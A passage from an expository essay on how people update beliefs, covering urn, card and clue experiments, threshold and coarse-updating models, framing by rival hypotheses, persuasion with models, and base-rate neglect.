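An average response can also hide people who do not respond at all. If half of a group moves by the full Bayesian amount and the other half does not move, the average looks like moderate underreaction. An experiment at the University of East Anglia in 2013 separated whether people respond from how much they respond. A computer picked one of two urns, and participants knew that the first had a 60% chance of being picked. One urn held seven white balls and three orange ones, and the other held the reverse, so every ball had a strength of 7/3, or about 2.3. The 245 participants saw eight balls in turn and gave a new probability after each, then repeated the task with six more urns.

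Some participants did only this task. Others had to work out the colour of each ball by checking whether a sum was correct. A third group could spend their time counting the 1s in a grid of digits, which earned them nothing.

| Condition | Share of draws after which the answer stayed the same |
|---|---|
| Urn task only | 38% |
| Colour given by a sum | 47% |
| Optional counting task | 55% |

A Bayesian would have changed her answer every time, and rounding accounts for few of these repeats. The researchers used a double-hurdle model, which estimates whether a person changes her answer and, if she does, how far she moves. A typical participant in the basic task had about an even chance of changing her answer when there had been no new evidence since her last change, and that chance rose as evidence built up. When she did change her answer, she moved about 80% of the way to the Bayesian one.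 In the group with the counting task, the chance of a change with no new evidence was about 40%, and a typical participant who changed her answer moved 56% of the way.

Participants differed widely around these averages. About half revised their answers almost regardless of the evidence, while just over a quarter waited until a good deal of it had built up. More than a third revised their answers too much when they did revise them.

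This experiment shows that people often fail to respond to evidence directly in front of them. It does not support a threshold on the strength of each signal. Every ball was equally strong, so a person with a threshold of 1.2 would have counted them all, and one with a threshold of 3 would have counted none. Participants also behaved as if they remembered the evidence they did not act on at first. Compte's updater, by contrast, permanently loses any signal she ignores, so a thousand weak signals affect her no more than one. Someone who accumulates weak evidence and eventually acts on the total is much less likely to make Robert's mistake. However, eight balls are easy to remember, and people may not manage this with evidence spread over years.

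### Clues that carry no information

The model's prediction is clearest for a signal of strength 1, which any threshold should exclude. *Fooling Yourself* (Albertazzi, Pin and colleagues, 2026) tested such signals with 379 participants at the University of Siena. One group read a story about a series of thefts with two suspects. In each of ten rounds, there was a 45% chance of a clue against the real thief, a 30% chance of one against the other suspect, and a 25% chance of one that mentioned neither. A clue against a suspect therefore had a strength of 1.5, and a clue that mentioned neither a strength of 1. The participants knew these probabilities. A second group faced the same problem with coloured balls. A third read the theft story but saw a message that there was no new clue in place of each clue that mentioned neither suspect.

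| | Story with uninformative clues | Coloured balls | Story with "no new clue" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed answer after an informative signal | 84% | 84% | 87% |
| Changed answer after an uninformative signal or message | 76% | 64% | 62% |
| Participants who typically went back towards 50% after the latter | 45% | 31% | 11% |

The second row overstates how often beliefs really changed. Participants answered on a slider with no marked starting position, so repeating an earlier answer exactly took some care, and they gave a different answer 62% of the time even after a message saying there was no news. The third row is more informative because it shows that many people who had become fairly sure of one suspect went back towards 50% after reading a clue about neither suspect.

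This error can be large. Four more clues against one suspect than against the other justify odds of about 5 to 1, or 84%, that the first suspect is guilty. A person who returns to 50% after an irrelevant detail has treated that detail as evidence favoring the other suspect by about 5 to 1. The screen reminded participants of the earlier clues in every round, so forgetting doesn't explain the error. In a simulation based on these responses, Albertazzi and colleagues found that the median person needed 41 rounds to become 90% sure of either suspect, compared with 29 when a message replaced the uninformative clues.

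This result makes one figure from the card experiment less reassuring. A few of the cards were completely uninformative, and 96% of the participants who saw one answered exactly 50%. But they had started at 50%, so they would have given the same answer whether they left their belief alone or went back to maximum uncertainty.

Compte's tally cannot produce this behaviour, because it moves only when a signal favours one of the hypotheses. A more realistic version would need a third kind of move, back towards zero.

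### More hypotheses and surprising news

Ba, Bohren and Imas (2024), in *Over- and Underreaction to Information*, varied the number of hypotheses as well as the strength of the signals. Participants saw a ball drawn from one of several bags with different mixtures of red and blue balls, and gave the probability that it came from each bag. With two equally likely bags, people generally underreacted. With three, most overreacted at every signal strength tested, and overreaction kept growing as the number of bags rose to 11.

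They explain this by a combination of limited attention and imprecise calculation. Suppose an asset is equally likely to be any of five types, with a 30%, 40%, 50%, 60% or 70% chance of rising in price. If the price rises, a Bayesian increases the probability of the best type only from 20% to 28%. Most people focus on the best type because it fits a price rise best, and they give it too much weight at the expense of the types in between. Imprecise calculation instead makes people respond too little. This effect is stronger than that of limited attention when there are only two types, but weaker when there are many. Imprecision alone accounts for nearly all the predictable variation in people's answers in the simple tasks but only 36% in the complex ones, where the combined model accounts for 92%.

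The prior also affects how people respond to evidence. Ba and colleagues found that people underreacted to signals that confirmed what they already thought likely and overreacted to surprising ones, even with only two bags. The rule of skipping small updates predicts this but a fixed threshold doesn't, so on this point the evidence favours a cost of updating over Compte's version of the theory.

Other recent experiments make it even harder to describe a person by a single step size. *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating* (2026) reports that people underreact to signals when they judge which hypothesis is true, but overreact to the same signals when they forecast future outcomes. Bastianello and Imas argue in *Biases in Belief Updating Within and Across Domains* (2026) that people who neglect one feature of a problem overreact to weak signals and underreact to strong ones, while people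 who neglect several can overreact to both.

### A fixed step compared with the measured response

With two hypotheses and an even prior, Compte's rule can be compared directly with the curve from the first card study. The table gives the belief after one signal. The last column assumes a threshold of 1.2 and a power of 3.

| Strength of signal | Bayesian | Average participant | Fixed step |
|---|---|---|---|
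| 1.02 | 50.5% | 51% | 50% |
| 1.1 | 52% | 54% | 50% |
| 1.2 | 55% | 56% | 75% |
| 1.8 | 64% | 64% | 75% |
| 3 | 75% | 72% | 75% |
| 10 | 91% | 84% | 75% |
| 20 | 95% | 88% | 75% |

Above the threshold, the fixed step errs in the same direction as people do. It treats every signal as if it had strength 3, so it overreacts to a signal of strength 1.2 and underreacts to one of strength 10. A power of 1.8 instead of 3 would also put the switch from overreaction to underreaction in the right place. The rule's errors are far larger than people's in the card task, but the gap is smaller for basketball. A fixed step corresponds to an exponent of 0 and Bayes' rule to an exponent of 1, so the basketball fans, at 0.41, were slightly closer to the fixed step. People may come closer to Compte's rule when nobody gives them the probabilities, although this is only one study.

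The model predicts no response to a signal of strength 1.1, which is below the threshold, but people overreact to it. Differences between people can't easily explain this. If each participant had a different threshold, the average response would rise smoothly, but most people would have stayed at 50% after the weakest signals, and almost everyone moved.

Compte's main conclusion may survive without the threshold. Take the rare pair of events again, and suppose that a person with perfect memory weighs every observation according to the measured curve. If there is no influence, the average contributions to her log odds on an influence are:

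- +0.0022 per observation from coincidences
- −0.0140 from one event without the other
- +0.0137 from observations of neither event

The total is about +0.0019, so her odds in favor of an influence that doesn't exist keep growing. They pass 1,000 to 1 after about 3,700 observations, by which time a Bayesian's odds would be about 1,000 to 1 against it. This happens mainly because she overreacts to the many empty observations.

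If she ignored the empty observations and weighed the rest in the same way, she would make the opposite mistake. The total would be −0.0118 without an influence and −0.0067 with one, so she would reject the influence even if it were real. She would reach the truth in both cases only if she gave the empty observations between 1.6 and 2.7 times their proper weight. The curve implies 3.2 times, but this is an extrapolation, since an empty observation has a strength of only 1.005 and the weakest card had 1.02. Which error she makes depends on how people treat evidence weaker than anyone has tested. In either case, a moderate, smooth distortion of strength is enough to give her a false belief in the long run.

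### Signals that nobody points out

Every experiment described here presented signals to participants and then asked for their beliefs. Asking suggests that the signal deserves some response. Augenblick and colleagues state that their theory applies when people pay attention to a piece of information, and allow that in other cases people may "simply ignore very weak information".

A person can ignore a signal in two ways. She can notice it, judge it too weak to matter and leave her belief unchanged, which is how Compte describes his updater. The card experiments are strong evidence that people don't do this for signals as weak as 1.02. She can also fail to register the signal as evidence. This would have the same effect on her tally, but a task that shows each card on a screen can't detect it.

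Two of the experiments suggest that this second kind of ignoring is common. At East Anglia, an unpaid distraction made people less likely to respond to balls of strength 2.3, even though they had good reason to use them. At Siena, people's tendency to go back to 50% mostly disappeared when a message saying there was no news replaced the irrelevant clue, so their response depended on whether something looked like a clue.

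A midwife who believes in the lunar effect could easily overlook a quiet night under a full moon as evidence against it. If a colleague pointed out each such night, she might well count it, and perhaps give it too much weight. But on the ward she has other work to do, and nobody asks her how likely the effect is. A closer test would place signals of different strengths within another task, leave people to notice them, and ask for their beliefs only at the end. If people missed weak signals more often than strong ones, Compte's threshold would reasonably describe what they notice, even though it poorly describes how they respond to what they have noticed.

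## Which alternative a hypothesis is compared with

The strength of a signal depends on how probable it is under each of the two hypotheses being compared. If a person replaces one of them, evidence that she would have noticed can become too weak to notice, and an observation that supported the hypothesis she kept can even count against it. Compte uses a biased coin to show the consequences.

### One coin, several rivals

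The coin lands tails 70% of the time. Suppose first that the updater compares this true hypothesis with the rival hypothesis that it lands tails 30% of the time. A tail favours the true hypothesis with strength 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, and a head favours the rival with the same strength. 70% of her updates therefore move her towards the truth. The same would hold if the rival were true, so the problem is regular.

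If the rival is instead 80%, a tail favours the rival with strength 0.8/0.7, or 1.14, and a head favours the truth with strength 0.3/0.2, or 1.5. The coin hasn't changed, but 70% of her moves now go the wrong way. With K = 2, she leans towards 80% about 83% of the time. If the coin really did land tails 80% of the time, she would lean that way 94% of the time, so her belief is much the same in either case.

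A Bayesian avoids this because she gives each head more weight than each tail. In ten typical tosses, the seven tails divide her odds on the truth by 2.5 and the three heads multiply them by 3.4, so her odds rise by about a third. The same tosses move the tally seven steps away from the truth and three steps toward it.

The threshold decides which mistake the updater is exposed to:

- If β is below about 0.14, she counts every toss and drifts towards 80%, whichever hypothesis is true.
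- If β is between 0.14 and 0.5, she counts only heads and drifts towards 70%, whichever is true.
- If β is above 0.5, she counts nothing and keeps her prior.

In the middle range, she happens to be right about this coin, but she would reach the same conclusion about a coin that landed tails 80% of the time.

In the next table, the coin stays at 70% and β at 0.2, and only the rival changes. The last column shows roughly how many tosses a Bayesian needs, on average, to reach odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the truth.

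| Rival | Strength of a tail | Strength of a head | She counts | Her tally drifts towards | Bayesian's tosses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.33 for the truth | 2.33 for the rival | both | whichever is true | 9 |
| 60% | 1.17 for the truth | 1.33 for the rival | heads only | 60%, whichever is true | 139 |
| 80% | 1.14 for the rival | 1.50 for the truth | heads only | 70%, whichever is true | 106 |
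| 90% | 1.29 for the rival | 3.00 for the truth | both | 90%, whichever is true | 19 |

A closer rival only slows the Bayesian's learning, though it can slow it a great deal. After 106 tosses, she would still lean towards the 80% rival about one time in eight.

How far a rival is from the truth does not predict whether Compte's updater rejects it. She accepts the 90% rival, which a Bayesian rejects after about 19 tosses, yet she rejects the 80% rival, which is much closer to the truth. Against the 60% rival, two heads are enough to bring her tally to its limit, which takes about seven tosses on average. With d = 3 and an even prior, she is then 90% sure of a false hypothesis, and no later toss can change her belief.

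Only the first problem in the table is regular. When she counts every toss, tails always favour the higher of the two rates, so any coin that lands tails more than half the time pushes her towards that rate. She can tell two coins apart only if one lands mostly tails and the other mostly heads. Compte adds that judging short sequences of tosses instead of single ones eases this difficulty but may not remove it.

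This error doesn't depend on a threshold. Suppose a person with a perfect memory weighs every toss according to a curve like the one Augenblick and colleagues measured. She will reach the truth against the 80% rival only if her exponent, which measures her sensitivity to strength, is above about 0.76. The average exponent was about 0.76 in the first card study, but lower in the second and among the basketball fans. At those lower values, her odds on the false hypothesis would grow without limit. Both strengths involved, 1.14 and 1.5, are within the range the card experiments tested, so this conclusion needs less extrapolation than the one about rare coincidences.

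### A third hypothesis

Adding a hypothesis can be as harmful as replacing one. In another of Compte's examples, a person sees sequences of six draws, each a 0 or a 1, and wonders whether each draw depends on the one before. She considers three hypotheses, under which a draw repeats the previous one with probability 2/3 (positive autocorrelation), 1/3 (negative autocorrelation) or 1/2 (independence). With more than two hypotheses, Compte defines the strength of a signal as its probability under the best-fitting hypothesis divided by its probability under the next best.

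| Reversals in the run | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-fitting hypothesis | positive | positive | positive | negative | negative | negative |
| Strength | 4.2 | 2.1 | 1.05 | 1.05 | 2.1 | 4.2 |
| Probability if draws are independent | 3% | 16% | 31% | 31% | 16% | 3% |

Independence is never the best-fitting hypothesis. Even a run with two reversals, which looks random, is slightly more probable under positive autocorrelation than under independence. No threshold can help her, because she has no signals in favour of independence to count.

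Compte extends the tally by giving each hypothesis its own ladder of K steps, with all three meeting at zero. A signal for one hypothesis moves her one step up its ladder if she is at zero or already on that ladder, and otherwise one step down the ladder she is on. If the draws are independent, half the counted runs favour positive autocorrelation and half favour negative. With K = 2, she therefore spends a fifth of her time at zero and two-fifths on each of the two wrong ladders. With equal priors and d = 3, her belief in the true hypothesis, independence, never exceeds one third, and it is 9% at the top of either wrong ladder.

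She goes wrong because she records only which hypothesis each comparison favors. A run without reversals is 4.2 times as probable under positive autocorrelation as under independence, but 7.6 times as probable under independence as under negative autocorrelation. A Bayesian keeps both ratios. Independence never fits a run much worse than the better of its rivals does, and it often fits much better than the worse one, so over many runs the evidence favors it over both. The Bayesian needs about ten runs, on average, to reach odds of 20 to 1 against either rival.

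The updater could also succeed if she considered fewer possibilities. Suppose β is 0.2 and she compares independence with positive autocorrelation alone. A run with three reversals now has strength 1.9 in favour of independence, whereas in the three-way comparison it was negligible evidence for negative autocorrelation. The problem has become regular, since 73% of the runs she counts favour independence when the draws are independent, and 69% favour positive autocorrelation when they are positively autocorrelated.

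In runs of ten draws, independence fits best when there are four or five reversals, which happens about half the time if the draws are independent. But those runs have a strength of only 1.2, compared with 13 for a run with no reversals. Compte describes the evidence for independence as frequent but "never quite striking". A threshold slightly above 1.2 removes all the evidence for independence.

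### When none of the hypotheses is true

A Bayesian's immunity to framing depends on having the truth on her list of hypotheses. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that if the truth is missing, she gives almost all her belief to a set of hypotheses in the long run, but her belief need not settle within that set if it contains more than one. For a finite list, the set consists of the hypotheses closest to the truth in Kullback–Leibler divergence, which also governs how fast she learns. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, proved a similar result for infinite-dimensional models.

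Framing can then determine what a Bayesian comes to believe. Suppose the coin lands tails 70% of the time. If she compares the hypotheses that it does so 30% and 80% of the time, she becomes certain of 80%. If she compares 60% with 80%, she becomes certain of 60%, which is slightly closer to the truth on this measure (0.022 against 0.028). The tosses alone don't lead her to give up both hypotheses in either case.

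A tie produces Berk's unsettled case. Suppose she watches a fair coin and considers only two possible chances of tails, 30% and 70%. Each tail multiplies her odds on 70% by 7/3 and each head divides them by 7/3, so the odds wander with no tendency to return to even. After 100 tosses, there is about a 60% chance that she gives odds of at least 160 to 1 on one of the two false hypotheses. Given enough further tosses, she will become just as sure of the other.

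Some departures from Bayes' rule do better in this situation. *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models* (Bervoets, Faure and Renou, 2024) analyses a person who moves only part of the way from her current belief to the Bayesian one. The fraction she moves shrinks as evidence accumulates, and could be 1/n at the nth observation, for example. The paper proves that her predictions converge to those of the best mixture of her hypotheses. In the comparison of 60% with 80%, she would end up dividing her belief equally between them and so predict tails with a probability of 70%, the true probability, while a Bayesian would predict 60% for ever. If one of her hypotheses is true, she learns that it is, as a Bayesian would.

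This supports underreaction in general, but not the threshold that Compte's updater uses. The cautious person reduces her response to every signal in the same proportion, so she preserves the balance between strong and weak evidence, which a threshold destroys.

### How people respond to the alternatives they are given

In most experiments on framing, people make a single judgement, and the experimenters vary the alternatives they see. The best-known account of the results is support theory, from Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler's *Support Theory* (1994). They attach probabilities to descriptions of events, not to the events themselves. Each description has a degree of support. When B is the only alternative to A, the judged probability of A is the support for A divided by the combined support for A and B. Spelling out what a description includes usually raises its support. "Death from a traffic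 accident, drowning, electrocution or any other accident" therefore seems more probable than "death from an accident", though the two mean the same.

Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, found the effect in doctors. They described a young woman with abdominal pain to 59 hospital doctors at Stanford. Half divided 100% probability among gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half had three more named diagnoses on their list. Naming these should only have divided the probability of "none of the above", but the second group gave gastroenteritis an average probability of 16%, compared with 31% in the first group.

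In a second study, 52 doctors in Tel Aviv each judged the probability of one of four possible outcomes for the same heart patient, ranging from death in hospital to survival for more than ten years. The four average probabilities added up to 164%. When the only two possibilities were surviving the hospital stay or dying during it, the averages from two groups of medical students added up to 99%. People therefore neglect alternatives that nobody has spelled out, rather than simply exaggerating whichever outcome they are asked about.

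The number of alternatives a question suggests can affect the probability people give, even when nobody lists those alternatives. Fox and Rottenstreich, in *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*, compared two ways of asking about next week's weather. Asking whether Sunday will be hotter than every other day suggests two cases, Sunday or not Sunday, and moves answers towards 1/2. Asking whether the hottest day will be Sunday suggests seven cases and moves answers towards 1/7. *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* reports that answers also move towards an even split when analysts ask for probabilities over a stated list of events.

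The effect seems real but variable. According to *Entropy Regularized Belief Reporting* (2025), many experiments have found it, including some in which people's choices affected their pay. Ding and Feldman (2025) repeated the earlier study in *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*. They called their replication mostly successful but found that the effect depended more on context than they had expected.

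If a list of alternatives changes only a person's prior odds, a Bayesian will overcome the difference given enough evidence. Compte's updater won't, because her tally can multiply her prior odds only up to a limit. Suppose two such updaters start with the doctors' average probabilities for gastroenteritis, 31% and 16%, and both reach the top of a tally with K = 2 and d = 3. The first ends at 80% and the second at 63%, and more evidence of the same kind won't bring them together. None of these experiments followed people as evidence accumulated, so we don't know whether real people behave like this.

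Two other habits distort the evidence itself, so they could keep misleading people who go on collecting it. One, which psychologists call pseudodiagnosticity, is judging a signal by its probability under one hypothesis alone. A person with the 80% hypothesis in mind sees many tails, as she expected, and grows more confident without asking whether the 70% hypothesis predicts nearly as many. If she had started with the 70% hypothesis, she could have taken the same tosses as support for it.

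Positive testing means examining only cases in which one's hypothesis predicts a "yes". In a task devised by the psychologist Peter Wason, people are told that the numbers 2, 4, 6 obey a rule, and they try to discover it by proposing other triples. The rule is that the numbers increase. Someone who suspects that they must increase by two, and proposes only triples that do, will hear "yes" every time. Both rules predict that answer, so it has a strength of exactly 1, and even a Bayesian could not use it to tell them apart. A positive test could still decide between "increasing by two" and a different rival, such as "all even", because the triple 3, 5, 7 fits the first but not the second. Whether a positive test is worth making depends on which alternative the person has thought of.

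### Choosing the comparison for someone else

If the choice of rival hypothesis affects beliefs, a persuader can change someone's mind without offering new evidence. Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2021) analyse this kind of persuasion in *Using Models to Persuade*. In their theory, a persuader proposes a model of data the listener already has. The model specifies how probable those data would be under each possible state of the world. The listener adopts it if, given her prior, it makes the data at least as probable as her existing model does. Compte notes that he sorts signals by the same test of fit, except that he adds a threshold and applies the test to one signal at a time.

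Their main example is an entrepreneur whose first two companies failed and whose next three succeeded. An investor initially considers every success rate from 0 to 1 equally likely and correctly believes that the same rate applied to all five companies. She puts the sixth company's chance of success at 57%. The entrepreneur then suggests that the success rate changed after the second failure, so only the last three companies matter, which raises her estimate to 80%. She accepts the suggestion because the record has a probability of 8.3% under it, compared with 1.7% under the true model.

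The comparison is unfair because the entrepreneur chose the moment of change after seeing the record. If the investor had given equal weight in advance to each of the four points where the change could have come, the record would favour "something changed" over "nothing changed" by only 2.3 to 1, not 5 to 1. Schwartzstein and Sunderam assume that listeners don't make this correction, don't discount for the persuader's motives, and can't invent models of their own. They report that their main results hold when listeners are more sceptical of biased persuaders or average over the models they hear.

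Even a credulous listener can be persuaded only so far, because a model that makes the data unsurprising gives her little reason to change her mind. A persuader must therefore give up some fit to gain influence. Suppose an investor thinks there is a 20% chance that a fund is good, and a broker needs to raise this to 50% by explaining the fund's high past returns. A model that multiplies the probability by 2.5 can give those returns a probability of at most 1/2.5, or 40%. If the investor's own model gives them 35%, the broker can succeed with a model that fits better. If the investor starts at 10%, the broker's model can give the returns a probability of at most 20%, while the investor's own model gives them 30%, so the broker will fail.

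Schwartzstein and Sunderam show that the effect of more evidence on long-run beliefs depends on whether the evidence is open to interpretation. With enough data that everyone reads in the same, correct way, no persuader can sustain a given false belief. More ambiguous data makes false beliefs easier to sustain. Any particular long record is very improbable under the true model, just as any particular sequence of 100 coin tosses is, so there is ample room for a tailored story to fit better. If listeners will consider any story, a persuader with enough ambiguous data can induce any belief that the unambiguous data don't rule out.

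That last assumption is extreme, and the authors call it unrealistic. They consider a simple case in which new data keep arriving and persuaders can revise their stories. Having to account for the new data sometimes restricts persuaders and sometimes gives them more freedom, but persuaders still gain from persuasion in the settings the authors examine.

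## How often beliefs are updated

Someone who uses Compte's tally can end up believing a different hypothesis depending on how many signals she chooses to collect before she updates, even if the hypotheses and the evidence stay the same. A Bayesian reaches the same belief however she groups the signals.

### Why large batches favour the truth

Compte considers someone who moves her tally at most one step after each batch of signals. If the batches are large enough, any problem in which the signal probabilities differ between the two hypotheses becomes regular.

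This follows from the law of large numbers, by the same reasoning Savage used for the Bayesian. The longer the batch, the more the average evidence for the true hypothesis outweighs luck. Nearly every large enough batch therefore favours the truth strongly enough to pass any fixed threshold.

An example is the coin that lands tails either 70% or 80% of the time. With single tosses and no threshold, most moves went towards 80%, whichever rate was true. A batch favours 80% if more than about 75.2% of its tosses are tails. Because 70% is below that cut-off and 80% is above it, a long batch usually favours the true rate. The table gives the share of counted batches that do so.

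| Tosses per batch | β = 0, 70% is true | β = 0, 80% is true | β = 0.2, 70% is true | β = 0.2, 80% is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 0.76 | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 0.47 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| 50 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.81 |

The problem is regular for a given threshold if both shares are above one half. Regularity does not improve steadily with batch size. At β = 0, the problem is regular with batches of two or three, irregular with four or five, and regular again with six or more.

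Small batches are erratic because the number of tails has to be a whole number. Three tails in four tosses is 75%, just under the cut-off, so that batch counts in favour of 70% although its strength is only 1.005. This result occurs 41% of the time whichever rate is true. With five tosses, four tails is among the most common results, and because 80% is above the cut-off, it counts against 70%.

A threshold can make a problem regular or irregular. At β = 0.2, the updater ignores the nearly neutral batch of three tails and a head, and the problem with batches of four becomes regular. With batches of three, the same threshold makes the updater ignore two tails and a head, which has a strength of 1.15 and is the most common evidence for 70%, so that problem becomes irregular. Compte notes that the threshold plays a key role when the sequences are short.

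Larger batches make her tally more accurate here, but it takes more tosses to settle. With K = 2 and batches of ten, the tally leans the right way 68% of the time if the rate is 70%, and 79% of the time if it is 80%. With batches of 50, these figures rise to 92% and 95%. A five-state tally needs about ten counted updates to settle, which means about 500 tosses in batches of 50.

Batching helps even with the rare coincidence, which no threshold could make regular. If she collects 400 observations before each update and uses no threshold, about 78% of her batches favour the truth when there is no influence, and about 74% when there is one. A batch with one coincidence and the usual number of single events now counts against the influence, as it should. However, few people who wonder about such a coincidence would wait for 400 observations before updating.

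She would also need to weigh the observations within each batch correctly. Compte acknowledges that batches may demand more thought, but argues that mistakes in judging them are harmless if they don't systematically favour one hypothesis. One obvious shortcut does. If she judges ten tosses by counting how many favour each hypothesis, she will treat any batch with more tails than heads as evidence for 80%, since every tail favours 80%. A coin with a true rate of 70% produces such a batch 85% of the time, so she would do even worse than with single tosses, and longer batches would mislead her more often. To benefit from batches, she has to look at the proportion of tails and know that the dividing line is near 75%.

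Batching affects a person's final belief unless they keep a tally. Suppose a person sees 100 cards of strength 1.02 that all favour the same deck. A Bayesian ends with odds of about 7 to 1. Someone who overreacted to each card as Augenblick and colleagues' average curve implies, and remembered everything, would reach 87 to 1. If she saw all the cards at once and applied the curve to their combined strength, she would reach only 4 to 1.

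### Beliefs that can take only a few values

Batch size matters in a different way in Jakobsen's model of coarse Bayesian updating, where a person can hold only certain beliefs. With two hypotheses, a belief is a number between 0 and 1. The person divides that range into intervals, or cells, each with one representative belief. After a signal, she only needs to work out which cell contains the Bayesian posterior, and she then adopts that cell's representative belief.

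Jakobsen suggests that someone might think this way because, for example, they are choosing between a few theories, each with its own standard of proof, or they find the exact calculation too difficult. The cells can differ from person to person and need not be optimal. Wilson's best rule for a person with limited memory has the same form, with one cell for each memory state.

The model describes a response to one signal, and Jakobsen extends it to a series in three ways:

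- Under the whole-history rule, she goes back to her original prior each time, combines it with every signal so far, and finds the right cell for the result.
- Under the signal-by-signal cell rule, she treats her current belief as her prior, combines it with the latest signal alone, and finds the right cell.
- Under the distortion rule, she changes the strength of each signal in a fixed way and then applies Bayes' rule exactly.

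Cells and distortions describe the same behaviour for a single signal but give different results over a series. By Proposition 2, the order and grouping of signals never affect the whole-history rule. If a Bayesian would learn the truth, and one cell contains every belief close enough to certainty in it, a person following this rule settles on that cell's representative, which may fall short of certainty but is in the same cell as the truth.

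The other two rules don't have this protection. By Proposition 3, the beliefs produced by the distortion rule don't depend on the order of the signals, but they can depend on how the signals are grouped. Under the cell rule, both order and grouping can matter. For instance, if one signal brings two different beliefs into the same cell, it erases the difference that earlier evidence had made between them.

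Under the distortion rule, the person's belief converges to whichever hypothesis has the highest average support from the distorted signals, which need not be the true one (Proposition 4). Beliefs under the cell rule may never converge.

Jakobsen gives an example in which a person converges to a false hypothesis. There are two signals, one for each hypothesis, and each has a strength of 4 and is correct 80% of the time. The person counts a strength-4 signal for hypothesis 2 in full but ignores every signal for hypothesis 1. If hypothesis 1 is true, four in five signals favour it, and she ignores them. Each of the rest multiplies her odds on hypothesis 2 by 4, so she becomes certain of it.

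Batching the signals would not prevent her false belief. If she took them in pairs and distorted each pair by the same rule, she would ignore mixed pairs and pairs for hypothesis 1 but still count the occasional pair for hypothesis 2, so she would reach the same belief more slowly. Only the whole-history rule would prevent it. The full record eventually favours hypothesis 1 overwhelmingly, and she ignores evidence for hypothesis 1, so she would return to her prior and stay there. Large batches help Compte's updater because, unlike her, that updater is willing to count evidence for either hypothesis.

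### A three-cell example

Under the cell rule, small differences in batch size can have large effects, as a simple case shows. A person can assign a hypothesis a probability of only 1/6, 1/2 or 5/6, and the boundaries between her cells are at 1/3 and 2/3. She starts at 1/2. Each signal is correct 60% of the time, so its strength is 1.5.

If she updates after every signal, her belief never moves, even after a million favourable signals in a row. One favourable signal would take a Bayesian from 50% to 60%, which is still in the middle cell, so she returns to 50% and starts from there again at the next signal.

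If she takes the signals in pairs, two matching signals have a combined strength of 2.25. That takes her from 50% to 69%, just over the boundary, so she adopts 5/6. Two opposing signals would then reduce her odds from 5 to 2.2, which is again 69%, so she would stay at 5/6. The first matching pair therefore fixes her belief for good. Both signals in a pair are correct 36% of the time and incorrect 16% of the time, so she ends up permanently wrong with probability 0.16/0.52, or 31%.

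When she takes signals in threes, three opposing signals have a strength of 3.4, enough to move her from 5/6 back to the middle cell, so she can now recover from a mistaken belief. The next table shows her long-run beliefs if the hypothesis is true.

| Signals per update | At 5/6 | At 1/2 | At 1/6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | never | always | never |
| 2 | for ever, with probability 69% | never | for ever, with probability 31% |
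| 3 | 72% of the time | 21% of the time | 6% of the time |
| 4 | 89% of the time | 5% of the time | 7% of the time |
| 5 | 75% of the time | 20% of the time | 5% of the time |
| Whole history | always | never | never |

Here too, a larger batch isn't always better. With batches of four, three signals against one are enough to move her from 1/2 to 5/6, but she leaves 5/6 only if all four signals oppose it. With batches of five, she needs at least four matching signals to move in either direction, so she spends more time undecided.

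When people update after every two signals, two people who watched the same signals could disagree permanently if one began a signal later, because they would group the signals into different pairs. Neither would have misread any evidence. The disagreement would last because each person's cells are wide enough that an opposing pair would not move their belief into a different cell.

### Losing some of the old evidence at each update

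In both models so far, frequent updating leaves each piece of evidence too weak or too crudely measured. Frequent updating can also be harmful if each update weakens the effect of earlier evidence. People tend to give too little weight to what they knew before a new signal, which psychologists call base-rate neglect. In a well-known problem, 85% of a city's taxis are blue and 15% are green. A witness who is right 80% of the time says that the taxi in an accident was green. The probability that it was green is 41%, but the most common answer is 80%, which ignores the proportions of taxis.

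Benjamin, Bodoh-Creed and Rabin (2019), in *Base-Rate Neglect*, work out what happens if people do this every time they update. Their rule is

new log odds = α × old log odds + log likelihood ratio of the new signal

For a Bayesian, α is 1. If α is below 1, a signal loses part of its weight each time another arrives. With α = 0.5, a signal has half its original weight after one more update, a quarter after two, and so on. These weights never add up to more than 2, so a person's belief never reflects more than two updates' worth of evidence, however many times she updates.

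Suppose again that each signal is 60% accurate. On average, it adds 0.081 to the log odds on the truth. If she updates after each signal, she in effect keeps two signals, so her long-run log odds average twice that, which corresponds to a probability of about 54%. If she updates after every 20 signals, each batch adds 1.62 on average. She then in effect keeps two batches, or 40 signals, and her long-run log odds average 3.24, a probability of about 96%.

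Her belief also never stops fluctuating around these averages. With single signals, it always lies between 31% and 69%. At α = 0.5, the latest signal outweighs all the earlier ones combined, so she leans whichever way it points, which is the wrong way 40% of the time. With batches of 20, she leans the wrong way about 6% of the time.

Frequent updating does less harm in this model than it can in Compte's. The average log odds of the updater here always favour the true hypothesis, because she weighs new signals correctly and forgets old ones regardless of which side they support. She stays too unsure and changes her mind too often, but doesn't drift towards a false hypothesis.

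The size of the effect depends on α. Benjamin and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that estimated α at 0.61 in experiments with a single sample of evidence and 0.88 in experiments with several samples in a row. At 0.88, the average with single signals would correspond to 66% instead of 54%. People in those longer experiments also gave new signals only about half their proper weight, which would lower the 66% to 59%.

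Surprisingly, the model predicts that weak evidence for a belief can reduce a person's confidence in it. With α = 0.5, someone who is 90% sure and receives a favourable signal of strength 1.5 falls to 82%, because updating weakens her existing belief more than the signal strengthens it. Benjamin and colleagues find support for this in an earlier experiment by Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky. People knew there was a 90% chance that a coin landed heads 60% of the time and a 10% chance that it landed heads 40% of the time. Hearing that six of ten spins had come up heads should have raised their confidence that it favoured heads to 95%, but the median answer was 70%. After five heads, which is no evidence either way, the median was 60%.

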